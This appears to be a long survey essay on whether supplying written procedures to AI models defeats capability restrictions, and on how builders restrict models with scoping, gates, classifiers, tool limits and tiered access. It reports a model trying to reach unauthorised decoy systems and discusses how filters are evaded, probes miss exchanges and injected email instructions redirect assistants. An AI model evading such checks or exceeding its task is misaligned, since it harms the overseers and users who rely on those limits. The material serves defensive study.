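Aycock and colleagues' result complicates the condition of statability. A grammar is about as close as anyone has come to writing down how to speak a language, yet the model made little use of it. The model did much better with examples, which a fluent speaker can produce without being able to state a single rule. A user with enough good examples may therefore not need a procedure to supply a missing skill.

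### Later work on grammars

Research since 2024 mostly agrees with this. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a Manchu translation test in which the system picked out only the grammar excerpts relevant to each sentence. Excerpts from a short grammar made the translations slightly worse, while excerpts from a longer one made them slightly better. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), other researchers have found that models have trouble with complicated rules and that finding the right rule for a sentence is itself a bottleneck.

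A grammar of a natural language is never complete, so a model translating from a grammar book might fail because the book leaves something out. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) rules out this explanation by testing models on invented languages whose whole grammar is in the prompt. Accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar got bigger and the sentences got longer. Models made mistakes in following the instructions, as they do in long sums, most often by choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, making up a new one, or leaving a word untranslated.

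However, Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones are much better at figuring out how a language works. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on unpublished puzzles from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, whose contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. Earlier studies had found that even the best models did poorly on such puzzles. In 2026 the leading commercial models had caught up, while models that anyone can download were far behind. Because the puzzles test finding rules, the results don't show that models have got better at applying rules from a book. But they are a good reason not to treat the 2024 scores as a lasting limit.

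### Agent skills

Most people who supply instructions to a model want it to do office or technical work, and they increasingly supply them as agent skills, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent's software shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when they seem relevant to the task. Skills are relevant to capability restrictions because they supply a procedure as input without changing the model's weights.

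Skills have spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million in public collections, though it may have counted some more than once. The typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, or two pages.

Li and colleagues also measured how much skills help. They assembled 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and media production, and estimated that 81 of them would take a human specialist more than an hour. An automated test checked whether the agent had completed each task. Each skill had to offer guidance for a whole class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. They ran 18 combinations of a model and the software around it, three times per task, with and without the skills.

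| Model and software | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 |

All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Some tasks improved much more with a skill. In one, which involved detecting network intrusions, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%. But 13 of the 87 tasks went slightly worse with skills, usually because the instructions prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed or replaced a better one that the model would have chosen.

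The average gain is probably too high as an estimate for work in general, because Li and colleagues chose the 87 tasks after discarding those on which skills made no measurable difference. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't say exactly which part of a skill helps.

A weak model with skills can match a stronger one without them. MiniMax M2.7 with skills scored 34.9%, slightly above GLM 5.1 without any. But skills helped GLM 5.1 more, and the gap between the two models was 14.6 points when neither had skills and 23.5 when both did. A developer who offers the public only a weak model therefore has to allow for instructions improving it, but someone with good instructions still has reason to want the strongest model available.

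### Short instructions and home-made ones

Skills with compact or standard-length text helped more than longer ones, raising the success rate by 19.0 and 21.5 points, compared with 14.5 for detailed skills and 0.7 for comprehensive documentation. Tasks with four or more skills also improved less than tasks with one to three, although the tasks with more skills may have been harder for other reasons. The most useful skills contained things an agent could not easily guess, such as the quirks of a data source, the exact format of a file, or a script with sensible settings.

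If comprehensive documentation adds almost nothing to a model's performance, owning a textbook on the subject is not enough. Somebody still has to find the few useful pages and cut the rest, which usually takes a person who knows the subject.

A model might be able to write its own instructions, in which case users would not need to have any. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their strongest combinations, asking each agent to write its own skills before attempting the task. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some agents wrote instructions they later failed to open, some used up effort on writing, and some confidently wrote wrong instructions. Only the last problem concerns what the models knew, so the result doesn't prove that they lacked the right procedure. It does suggest that a method written by the model is a poor substitute for one from an expert.

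### A test in which skills helped much less

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, June 2026) reports far smaller gains. Its benchmark has 22 skills and 382 workplace tasks for six professions, including data scientists and project managers. In the basic test, each of 13 models received the task and the relevant skill in a single prompt and had one attempt to answer, without tools. An answer counted only if it passed every check.

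OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini scored 44.0% without skills and 39.5% with skills the researchers adapted from public sources. On infrastructure tasks, its score fell from 60.0% to 43.7%. With a second set of skills, drafted by a leading language model, it scored 44.9% overall.

Belikova and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.8 points, but for each model they count whichever set of skills worked better, handcrafted or generated. Across the 13 models, the handcrafted skills alone changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point, and the generated skills alone raised it by about 2.7 points.

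Several differences could explain why skills helped so much more in *SkillsBench*. Its agents could run the scripts that came with a skill, see what went wrong and try again, and *SkillsBench* had discarded tasks on which skills made no difference. Some of Belikova and colleagues' handcrafted skills were also very narrow. Their database skill explains how to convert an unfamiliar database into a particular file format, which is little help with any other database task, while the generated version is a general reference. Another of their experiments also suggests that skills help less outside the work they were written for. They refined a skill for handling PDF files on the work of one profession at a time, which raised scores in that profession by 6.2 or 11.7 points. Swapping the two refined skills between the professions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

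A user who has a procedure for a similar task may therefore be worse off than one who has none. The generated skills also raise the possibility that a user could get a missing procedure from another company's model without the restriction. In this test, such a procedure would have added less than three points on average, though the models had no tools to make full use of it.

### Why skills help and why they fail

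Measuring what instructions contribute requires comparing runs with and without them. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's runs on the same task with no help, with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and with a skill based on those records. Across 528 such comparisons, the agent succeeded 59.1% of the time with no help, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skill. Agents given the records often ran out of time, probably because the records were full of detours and failed attempts.

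A language model then classified what the skill had done in each run. In 65.7% of cases, the skill had mainly given the agent an order of steps, a checklist or a way of checking its work. It had supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5%. With a skill, failures in setting up the software for a task fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while mistakes in the underlying method fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The agent ignored or misapplied the guidance in 10.0% of the runs with a skill, for example by following it when a condition for using it didn't hold.

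On this account, skills mostly make a model more reliable at tasks it can already partly do. But a model trained on filtered data needs the supplied text to do what such text did in only 4.5% of these runs. The average gain from skills therefore can't be used to estimate how much instructions would help such a model. Its gain might be lower, since it would have less to build on, or higher, since it would have more room to improve.

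Li and colleagues' results by field give some support to the second possibility. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains were largest where training data contains few examples of the specialised procedures. This is plausible, but they didn't measure what the training data contained, and the fields differ in many other ways. Models with filtered training data did well on open-book questions, but answering those required only a fact from the passage, not hours of work.

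### What a model adds for someone who has the procedure

These benchmarks compare a model's performance with and without instructions, so they measure how much the instructions help the model. How much the model helps a person who already has the instructions matters more for judging a restriction, but none of these studies measured that. Measuring it would require giving the same instructions to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model.

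Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of completing a task alone and a 40% chance with a good written guide. An unrestricted model would raise the chance without the guide from 5% to 60%, a gain of 55 points. A restricted model would add nothing without the guide, but with it would raise the chance from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points. In this example, supplying the guide completely defeats the restriction, but the restriction still reduces how much the model contributes and how many people it can help.

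How much the model still contributes once the procedure is supplied depends on the person using it. An expert with a complete procedure could do the task without the model, so the model mainly saves time. That can be a lot of time, since 28 of the *SkillsBench* tasks would take a specialist more than four hours. A beginner with the same document may not understand it or may be unable to write the code it calls for, in which case the model carries out most of the task.

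Someone with good material may also have alternatives to a general-purpose model. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the Kalamang book's example sentences in an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but did worse in the other direction. A restriction on Gemini would have made little difference to a person with those sentences and the skill to train a model.

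### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, such as how to tell by touch that dough is ready. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) refer to a psychological theory that experts differ from beginners less in the facts they know than in their stock of habits, which the right situation triggers automatically. An expert who acts without thinking may struggle to list what she does, and may leave out the part that matters because it seems too obvious to mention.

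The benchmarks provide little evidence about tacit skills because of how their tasks were chosen. Every *SkillsBench* task needs an automated test and a reference solution that passes it, so somebody has written down at least one way of doing each task. Belikova and colleagues deliberately leave out open-ended creative work. Both benchmarks therefore favour work where written instructions are most likely to help, and a restriction on a function that depends on tacit skill is probably harder to bypass than their figures suggest.

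Even on these tasks, agents with expert instructions failed about half the time on average. Some of those failures may have occurred because the instructions left out tacit knowledge, but the models could equally have misapplied good instructions, and the scores don't show which.

Examples can convey some tacit knowledge that instructions leave out. The Kalamang examples conveyed what the explanations did not, and a person who can't say what makes a good translation can still collect good translations. This works when a few hundred examples fit into a prompt and the skill shows in the text. It would be much less useful for a skill that depends on how something feels, smells or sounds.

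### When the system finds the procedure

With a search tool, the user may not need to have the procedure. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt, so naming the task can be enough.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYTHING2SKILL*, tested this with commands for GitHub, a service programmers use to store and manage code. GPT-5.4 mini completed 64.7% of the tasks unaided and 76.5% when the system retrieved three documentation entries for each task. The researchers also had a language model convert the 110 documents into 179 skills beforehand. GPT-5.4 mini completed 82.3% of the tasks with retrieved skills instead of documents, and 94.1% with both. The user did not have to write, find or read any of this material.

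The GitHub test was probably small, since its four percentages match 11, 13, 14 and 16 successes out of 17. If there were 17 tasks, retrieving documents helped the model complete only two more. In a second test, with a program for processing tables, documents alone did better than skills alone, but combining them again worked best, at 98.85% compared with 81.6% for the unaided model. Both programs also have thorough public manuals, which may not exist for a function that a builder wants to restrict.

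Large collections make the right procedure harder to find. In a retrieval experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, the researchers increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, and the share of agents' used skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Success rates changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have been good enough, or the skills may not have mattered much in that test. Belikova and colleagues cite other research in which agents lost much of the benefit of skills when they had to search a large, disorderly collection.

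A user who searches for a procedure has to trust whoever wrote it. According to *SoK*, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major online marketplace and used them to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. An expert might notice that a procedure is wrong or dangerous, but a user who needs it because he lacks expertise will have trouble checking it.

A company that runs the search tool for its customers can decide which documents it covers, and so has some control over what information they possess. It doesn't have that control over people who run a downloaded model with their own search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the model would add little for those people, since they could search without it. The GitHub results are some evidence against this. The skills came from the same documents that the plain search used, but adding them raised the success rate from 76.5% to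 94.1%, so a model had done useful work by turning the documents into procedures.

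## How builders restrict general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

A company that sells access to a general-purpose model has little control over what its customers know or can look up, but it can decide which requests the model answers, which tools the model has and who may use it. Builders have developed restrictions of all three kinds since 2024. Researchers or the companies themselves have measured how often some of these restrictions fail and how often they interfere with permitted work.

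### Scoping a model to one job

Companies often use a general-purpose model for a single job, such as answering shoppers' questions, because the job requires an ordinary understanding of language. The model will then also write computer code for any shopper who asks. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared six ways of making a model refuse everything outside its purpose:

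- A system prompt tells the model to answer only certain kinds of request and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on permitted requests with good answers, and on forbidden requests with that refusal.
- Preference training shows the model both an answer and a refusal for each request, and trains it to prefer the right one.
- Circuit breaking, which other researchers had developed for dangerous subjects, disrupts the model's processing of any request outside its purpose.
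- A combined method applies fine-tuning first and circuit breaking afterwards.
- A probe is a small separate network that reads the model's internal numbers and decides whether to accept the request.

The IBM researchers took ten kinds of request from public collections. They usually trained each model on 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 forbidden ones. Then they tested it on more requests of the same kinds and on forbidden kinds absent from its training. The table gives results for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, with six permitted language tasks, including summarising articles and judging whether a review is positive.

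| Method | Permitted requests refused | Maths and programming refused (in training) | Other forbidden requests refused (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning the model to restrict its scope raised its score on permitted requests from 0.25 to 0.46, and the fine-tuned model refused almost none of them. But it refused only 28% of forbidden requests of unfamiliar kinds, while the original model refused 42% with the same system prompt.

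In further tests, fine-tuning did best when its training data included many kinds of forbidden request, and circuit breaking did better with few. Builders can usually collect varied examples, so Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe. They found circuit breaking hard to set up because a few more or fewer training steps could change its results greatly.

Scoping restricts which requests a model accepts. The study directly tests whether this restriction holds when a request supplies the procedure, although the researchers don't present it that way. One of the two kinds of request in the maths and programming column describes a function and asks the model to compute its result. With every method except the system prompt, the model refused at least 95% of the requests in that column. A model can therefore learn to decline a task even when the request explains how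 to do it.

However, none of these requests was an attempt to get past a restriction. When the researchers tested hostile prompts separately, the methods that used circuit breaking resisted them best, possibly because circuit breaking changed how the model processed the whole prompt, while fine-tuning changed only how it processed the end.

What a restriction blocks also depends on the purpose the builder chooses. Yunis and colleagues also scoped the model to maths and programming, which made computing a described function a permitted task. Such a model accepts any procedure that a user can write as a function, much as Cohen's unalterable BASIC interpreter runs any BASIC program. Builders can choose a narrower purpose, and the researchers limited a model to summarising only news.

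### Gates that reject requests before the model answers

A scope gate leaves the model unchanged and rejects out-of-scope requests before the model starts to answer, which saves computation. Like scoping by training, it controls which requests are accepted. Researchers usually evaluate a gate by making it strict enough to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests and counting how many permitted requests it wrongly rejects.

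Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate that needs only examples of permitted text. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break up a model's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret, such as "terms related to business acquisitions". The gate keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and learns which ones usually follow which from one layer to the next. It rejects a text if the sequence of features is too unusual. These are some of the results for Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

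| Permitted text | Out-of-scope text | Permitted text wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from internet newsgroups | Short exercises in logical inference (RTE) | 3% |
| Posts from internet newsgroups | Film reviews (IMDB) | 62% |
| One of four news topics | The other three topics | 3% to 51% |
| Requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 15% |
| 150 specific kinds of request | Requests of any other kind | 83% |

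A service that turned away 83% of its legitimate customers would be useless. Shaheen and Mendelson think the 150 kinds of request were too specific for the features to tell apart, and a larger Gemma model reduced the error to 48%. Some mistakes also came from overlap between allowed and disallowed topics. When business news was in scope and technology news wasn't, the technology articles that most easily got through were mainly about companies' earnings, which a person might also have accepted.

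Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a guarantee about false rejections. Their gate computes a score for each request from one layer of the model, with higher scores for requests that look out of scope. To reject about 5% of permitted requests at most, the builder collects scores for a sample of permitted requests and sets the threshold so that about 95% of them fall below it. If the sample contains M requests and the builder will tolerate a share ε of false rejections, then:

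chance of rejecting a permitted request ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

With ε = 5% and 999 sample requests, the limit is 5.1%. The limit holds only if later permitted requests resemble the sample, and it does not guarantee how many forbidden requests the gate will catch.

With Meta's Llama 2 7B, the gate caught 95% of out-of-scope requests without rejecting any permitted ones on four of five test collections. On the fifth, made up of closely related questions from bank customers, it wrongly rejected 18% of permitted requests, compared with 83% for the best of four standard detectors. In other tests, with the threshold fixed in advance, the gate caught 94% of banking questions sent to a travel service, but only 4% of out-of-scope questions when both permitted and out-of-scope questions came from the bank collection. That 4% is no better than chance, because the gate had rejected about 6% of permitted requests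 in a different test.

Li and colleagues note that the gate's power depends partly on how well the out-of-scope examples used to build it represent the out-of-scope requests it later receives. A customer who goes off topic will probably send something similar to those examples, but a hostile user can look for requests that differ from them.

Rewording can also get honest customers' requests rejected. The researchers had a language model paraphrase 500 permitted banking questions without changing what the customer wanted. Their main gate rejected 13% of the paraphrases, and a version that measured how far a request was from the usual ones rejected all of them.

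The gate's operator can also keep a running score for a series of requests, which starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance. If the gate rejects requests no more often than it normally rejects permitted ones, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A company might use this score to detect a customer who splits a long procedure across many requests, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. It would work only if the separate pieces looked slightly out of scope, and harmless pieces may not look that way.

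### Filters on requests and answers

A general chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude isn't built for a single purpose, so Anthropic has trained filters to detect particular forbidden subjects, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls these filters constitutional classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

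In the first version, one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation. A single classifier now reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. It checks the answer while the model is still writing. To save computation, a lighter check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. In the final version, the lighter check is a probe that uses numbers the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5%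 of traffic to the classifier.

Anthropic tested each version by having people try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A serious failure in the table means that one method worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
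| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then classifier | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the original design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1%. Refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

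The failures are also too few to rank the versions with confidence. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average. If failures were independent, there would be a 12% chance of at most one. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the paid testing programme found general methods against the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

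Filters act on both parts of admission. A user who openly pastes in a forbidden procedure gives the filter more text to recognise.

Getting past a filter can also make a model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues found that one method that worked against the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. So a user may get a procedure past the filter in a form the model can't follow well. But the researchers warn that the difference between the two scores suggests people could find methods that lower performance less.

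The newest design also falls outside some assumptions of the theorems about filters, because its classifier reads requests and answers together and its probe has access to the model's internal workings. Whether the filter is reliable therefore has to be determined by testing.

A filter that stops 0.05% of requests stops one in 2,000, but some users will be blocked more often than others. The probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests, so many of the wrongly blocked requests probably come from biologists and chemists. OpenAI has also used a two-stage filter for biology, in which a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology.

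OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited computer security requests in tests designed to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and the safeguards may also occasionally interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's refusal rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI counted individual requests, while Anthropic counted methods that worked on most of a set of questions.

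### Limits on tools, steps and output

A limit on a model's tools can work without any judgement of what the user wants, whereas a filter has to recognise a forbidden task. Suppose an airline's assistant has three tools, which look up bookings, change seats and make refunds. The refund tool is an ordinary program that rejects amounts over £50. No instructions to the model can produce a single refund of £500, because the model can make refunds only through that tool.

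This means the condition of statability is no longer met, but the builder still has to consider combinations of permitted actions. Ten refunds of £50 also come to £500, just as repeated addition can replace a forbidden multiplication, so the tool needs a limit on the total too.

A code interpreter is harder to limit in this way, because the user can give it any program to run. The builder can keep the interpreter off the internet, so programs can still calculate but can't send messages or fetch missing information. A less strict option is to allow connections only to approved addresses, much as Linux lets each type of eBPF program call only the functions on a list. People who need other websites for legitimate work then have to download the material themselves.

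Limits on steps and output length restrict execution and have the same weaknesses as Ethereum's gas. They especially inconvenience customers who use agents for tasks that take hours.

Companies need outside controls because a model may not stay within the limits of its task. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 while it strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring, according to The National CIO Review. It later tested whether models given difficult tasks would try to reach systems they had no permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests, while Astra stayed within its task. Training a model to stay within its task changes how often it tries to go further, whereas a network block without faults stops the attempt.

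Sometimes the procedure comes from someone other than the user. An assistant that reads emails may encounter instructions written by a stranger and follow them. To keep such text from choosing the assistant's actions, a builder can divide the work:

1. One model sees only the user's request and plans the actions, such as finding the meeting date in an email and adding it to a calendar.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
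3. An ordinary program checks that the reply is a date and passes it to the calendar.

If the email contains other instructions, the worst result is a wrong date in the calendar. This design is one way to apply the trust levels that Glukhov and colleagues recommend. It blocks procedures supplied by strangers but not those supplied by the user. It also makes the assistant less useful, because the user can't ask it to follow the instructions in a colleague's email.

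### Narrow models

Another approach is to build a model that is good at one job and has little general ability. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* found that even random networks can be universal with the right code, so a narrow model may still be universal in the strict sense. But it lacks the broad understanding of language that makes a general model easy to program. Narrowness therefore mainly limits execution, because the model can't follow instructions it doesn't understand.

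Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that a network sometimes has to learn other tasks in order to learn the one it is needed for. They trained small networks on five artificial tasks using strings of 64 bits. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four bits contained an even number of 1s. In the fifth, harder task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, though they spent only a fifth of their training on it. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it, even after two billion examples.

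This is probably because a network can solve the hard task by working out the answers for the four groups and then combining them. Without the simple tasks, it has to discover a pattern in 16 bits all at once. Michaud and colleagues emphasise that the example is contrived, and that some narrow systems don't need broad training. For instance, a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from the general text that a language model uses.

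A builder can also prune a general model, removing the parts that contribute least to the wanted skill. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate families of bit tasks. The skills often shared neurons, and even after the researchers had removed as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little extra training often brought back some of the unwanted one. When they trained the network with a penalty for using many neurons before pruning it, the unwanted skill didn't return in the networks they examined, however much or little they had pruned.

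They also pruned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to specialise it in Python. Pruning followed by some retraining took less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. Removing parts at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, once they had retrained the model for a while. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons that a builder could keep while removing the rest.

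These language model experiments don't show that pruning restricts a model, because Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python. Python is also an awkward example of a narrow subject, since programmers can write any computable procedure in it.

If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a builder should be able to transfer a few of them to a narrow model and leave out the rest. If its skills all come from one general method, a narrow model as good as the best general ones may be hard to make. Michaud and colleagues leave open which is true. They note that the best systems in any field are currently general, so a customer who accepts a narrow model may also have to accept worse results.

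### One model with different access for different users

Anthropic and OpenAI have instead kept the restricted abilities in their most capable models and limited who may use those abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirected certain requests about computer security, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that couldn't complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5.

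Handing a request to a weaker model limits how well the system can carry out the task. It also serves legitimate users better than a refusal, because those whose harmless questions trigger the safeguard still get an answer. But the tests with agent skills found that written instructions improve weaker models too, so a builder who relies on this method should test the weaker model with expert instructions in the prompt as well as with plain requests.

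Anthropic's next release, on 1 September 2026, also came in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes, according to a passage quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. At release, only a set of US organisations had access to it, according to the technology site tbreak.

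OpenAI made a similar distinction within GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that such models raise new questions because they can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would release the model soon but at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. It would then widen access through Daybreak Blue, one of two access levels for approved defenders that it had announced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

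An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company planned to monitor how Astra performed with these testers and to expand access once it was confident in the model's "calibration".

These restrictions leave the capability in the model and control who may use it. When Fable 5.1 declines a task that Mythos 5.1 performs, its weights already contain the capability, so supplying a procedure would restore nothing. Whether a user can get the task done depends on whether they have access to Mythos 5.1.

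Deciding access by user also lets the company check an organisation's identity and work before granting it, rather than rely only on the user's word. The company then doesn't have to guess from one conversation whether a security question comes from a defender or an attacker.

Limiting access to approved customers shuts out legitimate users who aren't on the approved list. An independent security researcher may have the same need as a large company but no way to prove it, and an organisation outside the United States may have to wait. Approved customers can also misuse the model or lose control of their accounts. Anyone who stole the model's weights would have the restricted capability, whereas they would still have to supply the missing knowledge if the model had been trained on filtered data.

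### Layers and common failures

Builders can combine these measures so that a request has to get past several. Shaheen and Mendelson recommend using their gate with other filters, and with human review for high-stakes actions. If two checks make mistakes independently and each misses 5% of forbidden requests, only 0.25% will get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 1% of permitted requests, together they will wrongly reject almost 2%.

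In Anthropic's newest filter, the larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious. This two-stage design saves computation and reduces false refusals, but it can't catch a forbidden exchange that the probe misses.

The usual objection to layers is that they may fail on the same requests. Suppose again that the first check misses 5%. If the second misses half of those, 2.5% get past both, ten times the figure for independent checks. If the second check misses all of them, it adds no protection.

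Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that checks that work in different ways can cover some of each other's mistakes. They compared how different classifiers scored the same attempts to get forbidden answers. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier also stopped more attempts than averaging those of two classifiers. But the probe learned from the scores of another constitutional classifier, so a gap in the rules behind the training examples could affect both the probe and the classifier.

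Layered restrictions can also interfere with each other if they change the same weights. When Yunis and colleagues scoped a model to maths and programming, it wrongly refused none of the permitted requests after fine-tuning alone, 16% after circuit breaking alone, and 26% after one method followed by the other. With the six language tasks, the model refused 79% of unfamiliar forbidden requests after circuit breaking alone, but only 54% after both methods. Yunis and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods often preserves the benefits of both, but that the result suffers if either one fails.

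Layers of restriction are less likely to fail together if they act on different conditions. For example, data filtering makes the user find the missing knowledge, a filter on answers may block the result, and a limit on tools prevents some effects even if the other two fail. However, anyone who steals or otherwise obtains the weights can run the model without the company's filters, tool limits or access rules. A more capable model could also weaken several layers at once, because it might need less help from the user, follow disguised instructions more accurately and finish a task in fewer steps. A builder who tests each layer separately, or only with last year's model, could easily miss these shared weaknesses.
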